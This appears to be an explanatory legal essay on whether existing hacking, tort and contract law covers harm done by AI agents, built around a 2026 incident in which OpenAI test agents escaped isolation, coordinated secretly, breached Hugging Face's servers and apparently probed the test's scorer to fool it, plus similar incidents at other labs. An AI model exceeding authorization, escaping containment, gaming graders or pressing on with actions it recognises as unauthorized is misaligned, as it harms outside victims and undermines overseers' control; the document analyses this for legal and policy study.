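# Whether existing law already covers harm done by AI agents, and whether new AI statutes mainly create exemptions

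## AI agents, the law that applies to harm, and the questions in dispute

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or making purchases, with little step-by-step human direction. Most of the law that might determine who is legally responsible when an agent breaks into a computer, makes a bad contract or injures someone is older than AI agents. It includes the law on hacking, accidents, defective goods and contracts. Some lawyers and commentators hold that this older law already covers AI agents, and that AI-specific statutes are unnecessary and mostly exempt the industry from ordinary liability. Others reply that the older law leaves gaps that only legislation can close.

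### Agents and the people behind them

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out a series of actions for a user without continuous supervision. Much of the difference between an agent and a chatbot is the software that connects the model to outside tools such as a web browser. Nobody programs the agent's steps in advance, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different occasions. A system has more agency in this sense when it can work from vaguer goals, its actions reach further and it is better able to change course.

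Several people or companies may be involved in one agent. The developer trains or builds the AI model or system, the deployer puts the agent into use, and the user gives it a task. One company can fill all these roles, but they are often split. A news analysis, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an openly available model, runs it in another company's cloud and harms a third company with it. Interface calls this the "many hands" problem. The victim can see the harm but may be unable to prove whose decision caused it.

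Victims also differ in how they are connected to the agent. The user may lose money when an agent buys the wrong thing. A contracting party, such as a shop that sold goods to the agent, may find that the buyer refuses to pay. A third-party victim had no dealings with the developer or the deployer. Axios reports a small case from Australia, where a man asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another customer from the class. That customer is a third-party victim, and the business whose system the agent entered probably is too.

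### The kinds of law that may apply

Under current law, an AI agent is not a legal person. Nobody can sue or prosecute it, and it owns nothing to pay damages with. The legal question is therefore always which human or company is legally responsible for what the agent did, and different branches of law use different tests.

For most serious offences, the prosecutor must prove a mental element (*mens rea*), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. The man in the Australian case may never have imagined a break-in when he asked for a place in the class, and his agent has no state of mind that a criminal court recognises. The same difficulty arises under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) observe in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the US firm Ballard Spahr, that the act's mental requirements fit human actors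 and that no court had yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

Tort law allows a person whom someone has wrongfully harmed to sue for compensation, whether or not the two had a contract. Its most general form is negligence, which covers harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The injured person normally has to prove the failure and show that it led to the harm. Much depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, for example whether a reasonable developer could have expected an agent to attack a booking system to win a place in a class. Foreseeability matters much less under strict liability, because a defendant must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts usually reserve strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

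Product liability law holds manufacturers and sellers liable for harm from defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Lawyers dispute whether an AI system counts as a product. Contract law enforces agreements, including the terms of service that a user accepts when signing up for an agent. Those terms often limit what the user can recover if something goes wrong. They generally do not bind the customer who lost a place in the class, because that customer never agreed to them.

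All these branches of law apply mainly after someone has suffered harm, although the prospect of a lawsuit or prosecution may also make companies careful. Regulation can apply earlier, because a statute may require a company to test a system, contain it or report problems with it, and a regulator can then penalise a breach even if nobody was hurt. In a letter to Meta about a security incident in August 2026, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked for rules of this type: federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for the testing of the most advanced models.

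### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who say that "existing law is enough" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often does not support another.

The coverage claim is that existing law already applies to harm done by AI agents. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) relied on this claim in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* when he asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Whether existing law covers a harm is a question of legal rules, which judges can settle case by case.

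The sufficiency claim goes further than the coverage claim, adding that existing law, applied in this way, deters harm and compensates victims well enough. Reading statutes and precedents cannot establish this, because a law may apply and still achieve little. Victims may never discover who harmed them, may lack the records to prove it, or may have lost too little to justify a lawsuit. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that US courts that regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Victims would then have to prove negligence, when nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in AI safety. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

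The exemption claim is that AI-specific statutes mainly reduce the liability that would otherwise apply. Testing it requires comparing each statute with the law that would apply without it, and the result can differ between defendants. Interface explains that under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is not criminally liable for the way it drives itself, while the manufacturer or software developer becomes directly liable.

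Each claim can be true while the other two are false. For example, only the coverage claim would be true if negligence law applied to every developer, but victims could almost never obtain the records they need to win, and the legislature passed a testing law with a savings clause, which leaves existing lawsuits in force. Only the exemption claim would be true if existing law reached just a handful of the harms agents do and compensated even those badly, and a new statute barred the few lawsuits that could have succeeded.

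The claim that existing law is sufficient is harder to separate from the other claims, because a law must apply to some harm to deter anyone. But existing law could be sufficient without covering every case. Hacking law might not apply to a break-in that no human intended, and contract law might not help someone who is not a party to the contract, but the threat of negligence suits alone could still keep developers careful and get victims paid. If new statutes only added reporting duties, the sufficiency claim would then be true, while the general coverage claim and the exemption claim would both be false.

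The claim that new AI statutes mainly create exemptions depends in one respect on whether existing law covers the harm, because a statute can only remove liability that exists. Opponents of AI statutes therefore have a reason to argue that existing law covers harm broadly. But coverage alone does not make legislation unnecessary, because existing law must also be sufficient.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

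The main test case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could hack. During the tests, agents running on those models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had told the agents to hack software, but it had not told them to target Hugging Face or given them direct internet access. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. According to OpenAI (2026), the evaluation prompted models to pursue advanced attacks, and the company switched off the filters that block high-risk activity in its public products to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), described the episode as involving "dangerous actions that no human directed".

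Many of the agents had tasks that may have been unsolvable. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and sought outside help to pass the test.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the AI evaluation organisation and a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to take part in the attack. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning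 that the attack was out of scope for their tasks. One passage that OpenAI published includes the words "This is arguably unauthorized."

OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part, with its usual safeguards reduced. The harm to Hugging Face's customers appears to have been small. According to the company's timeline, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the test.

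Published figures for the attack vary, mostly because they measure different things. Hugging Face first counted more than 17,000 recorded events and later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, a period that includes preparations on other companies' systems. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to between 11 and 13 July. Cohen and colleagues wrote on 3 August that the roughly 17,000 actions took under two days.

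A more substantial disagreement concerns the agents' motive. OpenAI and Hugging Face both concluded at first that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference hardly matters for Hugging Face, but it could matter in court, because what OpenAI should have foreseen may depend on how closely the attack was tied to the task OpenAI had set.

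Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, that it did not know which model was responsible, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert on OpenAI's internal network led its staff to investigate. They connected OpenAI's agents to the break-in on 20 July, after comparing findings with Hugging Face, and OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

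There were earlier warnings. In late May, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July agents caused an outage of an internal service; OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. But California has since sued the company, and the state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable.

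Almost all the public evidence about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. METR took no payment for the investigation, though it accepted free computing credits. Its investigators spent only six days at the company, which could redact non-public information. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. Those conclusions concern the agents' behavior, and the company's investigation process was outside the agreed scope, so the report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The newsletter Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to make this much detail public.

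### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that in three incidents across 141,006 test runs, Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, had left the connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

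Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. This matters to whether existing law is sufficient, because victims who don't know about a break-in can't sue over it, even when the law clearly applies.

Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after searching about 481 million transcripts, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, and now attributed the behaviour partly to "recklessness", meaning a model's willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In criminal law, the word instead describes a defendant's state of mind. A model's recklessness in Anthropic's sense does not make its developer reckless in the legal sense, although a developer that knew of the tendency and ran the model anyway would be in a weaker legal position.

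In a separate case with a different deployer, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The model had internet access by design in those tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Meta followed on 5 August, disclosing that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) traced the cause to a configuration error, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Meta's spokesperson blamed Irregular for the error in a statement to CNN, which the software blogger Simon Willison reproduced in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). A victim in such a case has at least two companies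 to pursue, and each may blame the other.

Google's incidents were the last to come to light. Its Gemini model entered protected systems in three cases and stopped each time after determining that the target was a real company. Willison, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report of September 2026, notes that Google had known about the incidents since July but did not disclose them until the newspaper approached it. Google said the hacks did not warrant a public announcement because the model had withdrawn at once and done the companies no harm.

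## The argument that existing law is enough and new statutes create exemptions

After the break-ins of July 2026, senior US officials argued that ordinary lawsuits would keep AI companies careful and that new rules were unnecessary. Some of the industry's harshest critics also defended existing law, because they believed AI companies wanted new rules as a way to escape it. The two groups make mostly the same argument but have different goals.

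### The argument in five premises

1. General law applies to harm whatever tool causes it.
2. When an AI agent does harm, a court can find a person or company to hold responsible.
3. The threat of paying damages makes companies careful.
4. AI companies have the motive and the means to shape statutes about AI.
5. The statutes that result replace or weaken ordinary liability.

The coverage claim depends on the premises that general law applies and that a court can find someone responsible. The sufficiency claim also depends on a strong version of the premise about damages, that the threat of them makes companies careful enough and that victims get paid. The exemption claim depends on the industry's influence over statutes and on how those statutes change liability. The conclusion that legislatures should stay out altogether also assumes, though supporters seldom say so, that a legislature could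 not or would not add a safety duty while leaving ordinary lawsuits in place.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) is the fullest scholarly defence of general law. One of its test cases is defamation by machine, such as ChatGPT's false statement that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Dickinson points out that defamation law has never required the defendant to write the words personally. A company is liable if it publishes a false and damaging statement and is at fault, for example through careless design or by leaving the statement up after learning about it. This reasoning is persuasive for defamation, where carelessness about the truth is typically enough, but it applies less easily to crimes that require a mental element.

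Dickinson also cites the history of elevators as a warning. In early elevator accident cases, courts asked whether the owner had taken reasonable care. Legislatures then added detailed rules, some of them absurd. Many states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute, and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. These examples show that legislatures can write bad rules about a new machine, but legislatures also passed rules on brakes and ropes, and the history doesn't show that elevators would have been as safe without them. None of the rules Dickinson mocks released an owner from liability.

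Finding the responsible party can be difficult, as Dickinson concedes. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that is not there, and nobody may be able to say whether the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems caused the crash. Courts can presume carelessness when that kind of accident normally results only from carelessness. In the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a court let the claims proceed although the plaintiff's expert could not identify a specific software bug. Courts can also impose strict liability, or leave the loss with the victim and the victim's insurer. The last option legally settles who pays, but few people who call existing law "enough" have it in mind.

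Other lawyers doubt that a court will always find someone to hold responsible. The law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent might do something for which a human would face prosecution, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), few precedents show who must pay for damage caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be.

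Dickinson explains the industry's influence using the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries tend to gain control of the regulation meant to restrain them. A few large companies gain a great deal from a favourable rule, while each member of the public loses too little to fight it. The imbalance is greater in AI because regulators depend on the companies for technical knowledge.

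This is better evidence that companies can shape AI statutes than that the statutes will weaken liability. Dickinson expects capture to do damage mainly by letting established companies shut out smaller rivals, and a statute can do that by adding duties that only large companies can afford. Dickinson's one clear example of an exemption is Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post.

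The distinction between old general law and new special law is also less clear than the argument implies. Dickinson uses the CFAA as a case study in the dangers of technology-specific lawmaking, but Schneier cited the same hacking statute when he asked why nobody was charging OpenAI.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had much the same dispute about the internet in the 1990s. In "Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse" (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, argued that law schools should not teach a separate law of cyberspace, just as they should not teach a law of the horse. Many cases involve horse sales, races or kicks, but he thought students would learn more from studying contract, property and tort, which apply to those cases and to others. He also argued that because legislators understood the technology poorly and it was changing fast, they should make the basic rules clear,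 especially those on property, and let people bargain from there.

Lawrence Lessig, then a professor at Harvard, replied in "The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach" (1999) that the subject did have something general to teach. He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, which includes the design of software. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, but the operator of a 1990s website could not, so a ban on selling pornography to children was much easier to enforce in shops than online. Software designers could change that, and the law could push them to.

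For AI agents, Easterbrook's approach favours letting courts apply ordinary principles to each harm as it arises. Lessig's approach focuses on design. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test environment that engineers could have built differently, and a legislature might prefer to require better containment in advance. The prospect of damages may also lead engineers to improve containment, so the dispute depends partly on how strong that incentive is.

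### Sacks, Bessent and Lyons

The deregulatory version of the argument reached a wide audience in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had agreed. David Sacks, the White House AI and crypto czar until March and now chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied that the companies could slow down without government help. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected both a waiver of antitrust law and an approval regime for AI models. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes his central sentence: "Stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability".

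Sacks's objection depends largely on whether official approval "supersedes" lawsuits. Companies can need approval and still be sued, as drug makers often are. But federal approval of some medical devices does bar certain lawsuits over them, which is the outcome Sacks fears. His objection is therefore to one possible clause in an approval law, which a legislature could leave out.

Constantin observes that Europe has also chosen product liability, and that its strict rules will cover standalone software from 9 December 2026. But Europe needed new legislation to do this, and it also regulates AI directly.

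Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" and that the Hugging Face incident was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026). Stanciuc quotes Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "creators are liable for what they build and generate".

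Bessent also accused the companies of asking for such a shield, but Pringle describes different requests. Amodei wanted the US government to help make safety standards legally binding, and Altman wanted governments to put guardrails around the technology. A binding standard does not stop a victim from suing unless the statute bars the suit.

A year earlier, the law professor Daniel Lyons had made a more detailed argument in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Lyons criticises Colorado's AI Act, which requires companies that use AI in decisions about jobs, loans or housing to guard against discrimination, and New York City's requirement that employers audit AI hiring tools for bias every year. He argues that a job candidate rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased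 supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or a badly designed algorithm. He also argues that special liability for AI would discourage companies from adopting tools that might be fairer than human decision-makers, and would favour large companies, which can afford the audits and lawyers.

Lyons's article supports the claim that existing law already covers harm done by AI agents, but it counts against the claim that new statutes mainly create exemptions. He objects that Colorado and New York City add to ordinary liability. He also praises a Utah statute that adds a duty for businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers, and leaves older liability intact by preventing them from using AI as a defence under the state's consumer protection law.

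### Teachout's case for stronger old law

The law professor Zephyr Teachout, a long-standing critic of monopoly power, takes the exemption claim further than Sacks or Bessent. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she lists what AI companies have sought, including a federal moratorium on the enforcement of state laws, a new agency to license large models, and immunity from antitrust law. She regards them all as attempts to escape the law as it normally operates.

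Teachout suggests several reasons for them. Technology investors and executives grew used to the internet's special immunity, and experts in forecasting catastrophes may know little about law. Immunity could also be worth trillions of dollars, and companies find a new regulator far easier to control than an old one.

The items on Teachout's list would affect liability in different ways. Antitrust immunity is an exemption by definition. A licensing agency would not take away anyone's right to sue unless the statute creating it displaced other law. A moratorium's effect on ordinary tort suits would depend on which state laws it covered.

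Teachout explains more fully than Sacks or Bessent how damages make companies careful. Investors avoid products that carry high liability, so the most dangerous products never get funding. Securities law adds to the pressure, because a company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and the disclosure may drive investors away. Teachout cites cars, which became safer under the threat of lawsuits, and drug makers, which had to disclose risks that regulators had missed. This works only if investors expect victims to win. Investors have much less reason to avoid dangerous products if they think that courts will find no negligence or that victims will never learn who harmed them.

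Lyons and Teachout agree that the risk of litigation makes companies hesitate. Lyons sees this hesitation as a drawback because useful tools go unused, while Teachout relies on it to keep dangerous products from being built.

Lyons and Teachout also differ over the role of the states. Lyons begins with Senator Ted Cruz's call for a federal moratorium on state AI laws, then criticises the laws Cruz wants to stop. Teachout wants state attorneys general and private plaintiffs to keep enforcing the law, so that companies cannot escape it by capturing the federal government alone.

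Teachout disagrees with this argument most on whether present law is strong enough. She accepts that existing law covers harm done by AI agents and that new statutes create exemptions, but she thinks legislatures have weakened tort, consumer protection and criminal law. She wants to "radically strengthen" what remains, partly by giving private citizens and whistleblowers broader rights to sue, and then pass further safety laws.

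### The White House's pledges and warnings

In autumn 2026 the administration adopted the deregulatory version of this argument and combined it with voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September the White House presented an executive order and an accord with the companies. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to independent audits and to protections against unintended access to computer systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The headline of CBS News' *Trump and major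 AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) suggests that the accord is not legally binding.

A pledge of this kind does little to show that existing law is enough. A company that breaks it may owe a victim nothing, although a plaintiff might use the pledge in court as evidence of what the company considered reasonable care.

Within two weeks, Anthropic's reports of incidents involving government systems had led the White House to take a more active stance, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. It added that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Eastland reads the statement as a sign that the administration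 was more willing to invoke current law, but notes that the force did not specify the consequences of disobeying.

The demand fits poorly with the view that liability is enough. Tort law imposes no general duty to report an incident to the government immediately, so the force was asking for something lawsuits alone do not provide.

The force may since have softened its position. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an undated article on the website of the software company Emergent, reports that the force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. No second source confirms this. If the article is correct, the administration, which had refused the companies a liability shield, now favours a partial one that would protect them from regulators but not from lawsuits by victims.

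### Hawley, Altman and Marcus in 2023

A Senate subcommittee had debated the choice between lawsuits and regulation three years earlier, at a hearing on 16 May 2023 (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). Altman and the AI critic Gary Marcus both supported an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was sceptical because, he said, agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate. He asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" and suggested that Congress create a federal right of action so that anyone harmed by the technology could bring evidence to court.

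Altman answered that he thought people could already sue OpenAI under many other laws, unless he was misunderstanding how things worked, and he agreed that clearer laws about the technology would be good. Marcus objected that the older laws left gaps, for example over misinformation on a massive scale, and that litigation could take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM, which also had a witness at the hearing, would like to face a suit for $100 billion.

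Hawley's alternative to an agency was an AI-specific statute that would have added liability. So in 2023 he deeply distrusted regulators but was confident that Congress could write a good AI law. The claim that new AI statutes mainly create exemptions gives little reason for that confidence.

Hawley has since moved towards supporting both liability and regulation. In September 2026 he posted that AI companies should be "liable for whatever bad stuff their bots do" instead of receiving an antitrust exemption. Marcus (2026) quotes the post in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* and describes Hawley as a firm champion of both approaches. Stanciuc reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also proposed a bill that would make developers liable for not reasonably restricting their models' ability to hack. Altman still calls for government guardrails, and Marcus still wants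 both lawsuits and regulation.

### Whether liability makes regulation unnecessary

Marcus's 2026 essay disputes one step in the argument for deregulation. In an interview that Sacks later shared, the investor Joe Lonsdale argued that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, then criticised regulation. Marcus agrees that the companies should pay, though he says the administration had done nothing about OpenAI's security incidents. He argues that making companies liable is no reason to oppose regulation, since commercial aviation has and needs both.

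Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official whom Marcus quotes, extended the comparison to cars, medicines and financial services. In those industries, she wrote, the government sets standards, verifies compliance and investigates incidents, and companies are liable both for violations and for harm.

The comparison shows that liability and regulation can coexist, so having one is not in itself a reason to reject the other. Whether AI needs both depends on what each can do. A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt and can require reports of break-ins that victims fail to notice, as two did in the Anthropic incidents. Lawsuits can compensate victims and expose risks that a regulator has overlooked.

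Teachout's account of older industries suggests that liability and regulation strengthen each other. Product liability suits produced new information about dangerous products, which led to rules on seat belts and labels. The drug lawsuits she describes exposed risks that regulators had missed, so Marcus goes too far when he calls liability "pointless" without the right regulation.

One can defend tort law without opposing regulation. In an article for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence law as a way to govern the development of advanced AI models. He calls regulation of that development "anemic" and presents tort law as the main source of control only until such regulation becomes stronger.

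People who would rely on liability alone reply that agencies seldom work as their designers intended. Even people who favoured an agency conceded part of this at the 2023 hearing. Marcus warned that big companies might capture it, leaving rules that kept out small competitors and changed little else. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that AI companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

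These warnings are a good reason not to rely on an agency alone, but a weaker reason to have no agency at all, as long as people can still sue. Even then, a captured agency might do some damage, because a court may treat compliance with a lax official standard as evidence of reasonable care. The damage would be much greater if the agency's approval also barred lawsuits, since a company would then need to win over one regulator instead of facing many courts. Sacks and Teachout both fear this outcome. Leaving AI to existing law would not rule it out, however, because companies can also lobby legislatures to cap damages or narrow general product liability law.

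## Whether an agent's break-in is a crime under hacking law

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would almost certainly have committed a crime. The law professor Paul Ohm made this point to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, saying that the published reports would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The US law firm Alston & Bird (2026) drew the same comparison in July but added that the question is more complex when an agent does the hacking.

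At the same hearing, Ohm said that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). He was not claiming that OpenAI had committed a crime. His word swap supplies the intent that a prosecutor would have to prove. A company is generally guilty of crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit, because the law treats their intent as the company's own. An AI agent has no legally recognised intent to attribute to the company.

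The CFAA, at section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code, contains several offences. Four matter most for AI agents:

- (a)(2): intentionally accessing a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and so obtaining information
- (a)(5)(A): knowingly transmitting code or commands and so intentionally causing damage
- (a)(5)(B): intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and so recklessly causing damage
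- (a)(5)(C): intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and so causing damage and loss, whatever the offender's attitude to the damage

How these offences apply depends on what the humans wanted. A user might order an agent to break into a rival's email. A user might set a harmless goal, like the Australian who wanted a place in a fitness class, and the agent might hack a system to achieve it. Or a developer's test agents might attack a company that nobody told them to target, as OpenAI's did.

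### Who commits the offence

Individuals and companies can violate the CFAA, but an AI agent cannot, because it is not a legal person. A prosecutor therefore has to show that a human or a company accessed the computer through the agent.

The case is easy when the user ordered the hack. People normally break into computers by running software, and it makes no difference that this software chose its own method. Another federal provision, section 2(b) of title 18, punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it directly.

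*United States v. Morris* (1991) partly helps the prosecutor in the other two cases. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting software flaws and guessing passwords. Morris gave it no instructions after the release, but the court still treated its entries into other computers as his. A defendant therefore can't escape liability simply because the software ran on its own. But Morris had written the program to enter other people's computers, and neither OpenAI nor the man who wanted a fitness class had asked for that.

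### Whether anyone meant to enter

The CFAA originally punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986, and the Senate committee responsible said it wanted to exclude mistaken, inadvertent and careless access. Johnson reports that Justice Department policy similarly requires federal prosecutors to be ready to show that the accused knew at the time why the access was not allowed. The policy does not bind courts or private plaintiffs.

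A user who orders a hack plainly meets this test. The man who wanted the class is harder to judge, because he intended his agent to use the booking system but may not have intended it to get round the system's controls. His defence works only if "intentionally" covers the lack of authorization as well as the access, and both the 1986 committee's explanation and the Justice Department's policy suggest that it does. He would lose that defence if he watched the agent break in and let it carry on.

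OpenAI's position is stronger than his on this element because it had not asked its agents to use Hugging Face's servers at all. It had told them to hack test software that it was entitled to attack. A prosecutor could point to that instruction, but wanting to break into that software is different from wanting to enter someone else's computer without permission.

### Authorization and damage

Authorization is usually the easiest element to decide after a real break-in. Only Hugging Face could authorize entry to its servers, and the agents got in by exploiting flaws and using credentials they had no right to use. In *Morris*, the defendant had legitimate accounts on some computers in the network, but the court held that exploiting flaws in an email program to reach other computers was unauthorized.

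In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down. A police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. Because he was allowed to use the database, the Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, however improper his reason. The agent had no authorization at Hugging Face, but the fitness studio case is less clear. If the agent used a function that the booking system had left open to every customer, the agent's owner could argue that the access was authorized.

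Authorization depends on the owner of the computer, so telling Anthropic's models that they were in a simulation did not affect it. Anthropic's staff also thought the test environment was closed, which makes it hard to show that any human meant to enter a real company's systems.

The CFAA defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Removing a customer from a class would probably qualify, because it alters the studio's records. The malicious package that an Anthropic model published might also qualify. Copying files without changing them is more doubtful, but subsection (a)(2) requires obtaining information rather than causing damage, and OpenAI's agents downloaded private code. Most of the elements are therefore present in OpenAI's case, except intentional access.

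### The recklessness theory

Cohen and colleagues at Ballard Spahr look for a way around this problem in (a)(5)(B). They argue that a developer may be recklessly disregarding a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, switches off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to the internet. In OpenAI's test, the only connection was a link to a third-party proxy program, in which the agents found a vulnerability.

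This is a plausible description of how OpenAI treated the risk, especially since staff had already seen agents reach the internet in May. But recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies to the damage, and the defendant must first have accessed the computer intentionally and without authorization. Section (a)(5)(C) makes this even clearer, because Congress required no mental element for the damage there but still required intentional access.

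Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* in support, but the case shows the limit of their theory. Morris said he had not meant to do harm. He had tried to stop the program from copying itself too often, but he misjudged how fast it would spread, and it crashed or paralysed computers around the country. The appeals court held that a lack of intent to cause harm was no defence, because the word "intentionally" in the act as it then stood applied to the access and not to the damage. Morris was guilty because he had meant to get into the computers, so the case gives no basis for finding intent where a developer did not mean its agents to get in.

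*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has the same limit. A car owner claimed that a remote software update had damaged the car's communications system, and a federal court in Georgia found that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires. Porsche had chosen to send the update to its customers' cars, though it hadn't wanted to break anything. The court was also ruling at an early stage, when it takes the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the decision did not establish that Porsche had violated the act.

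A prosecutor could best use *Morris* to argue that launching hacking agents with a known way out is much like releasing a worm. The prosecutor would need evidence that someone at the company expected the agents to leave and ran the test anyway. Showing only that the company should have expected them to leave would support a claim of carelessness, but would not prove a crime that requires intentional access.

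### Wilful blindness and repeated incidents

Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, courts sometimes treat a defendant who deliberately avoided learning a fact as though the defendant had known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that the defendant must both believe that the fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

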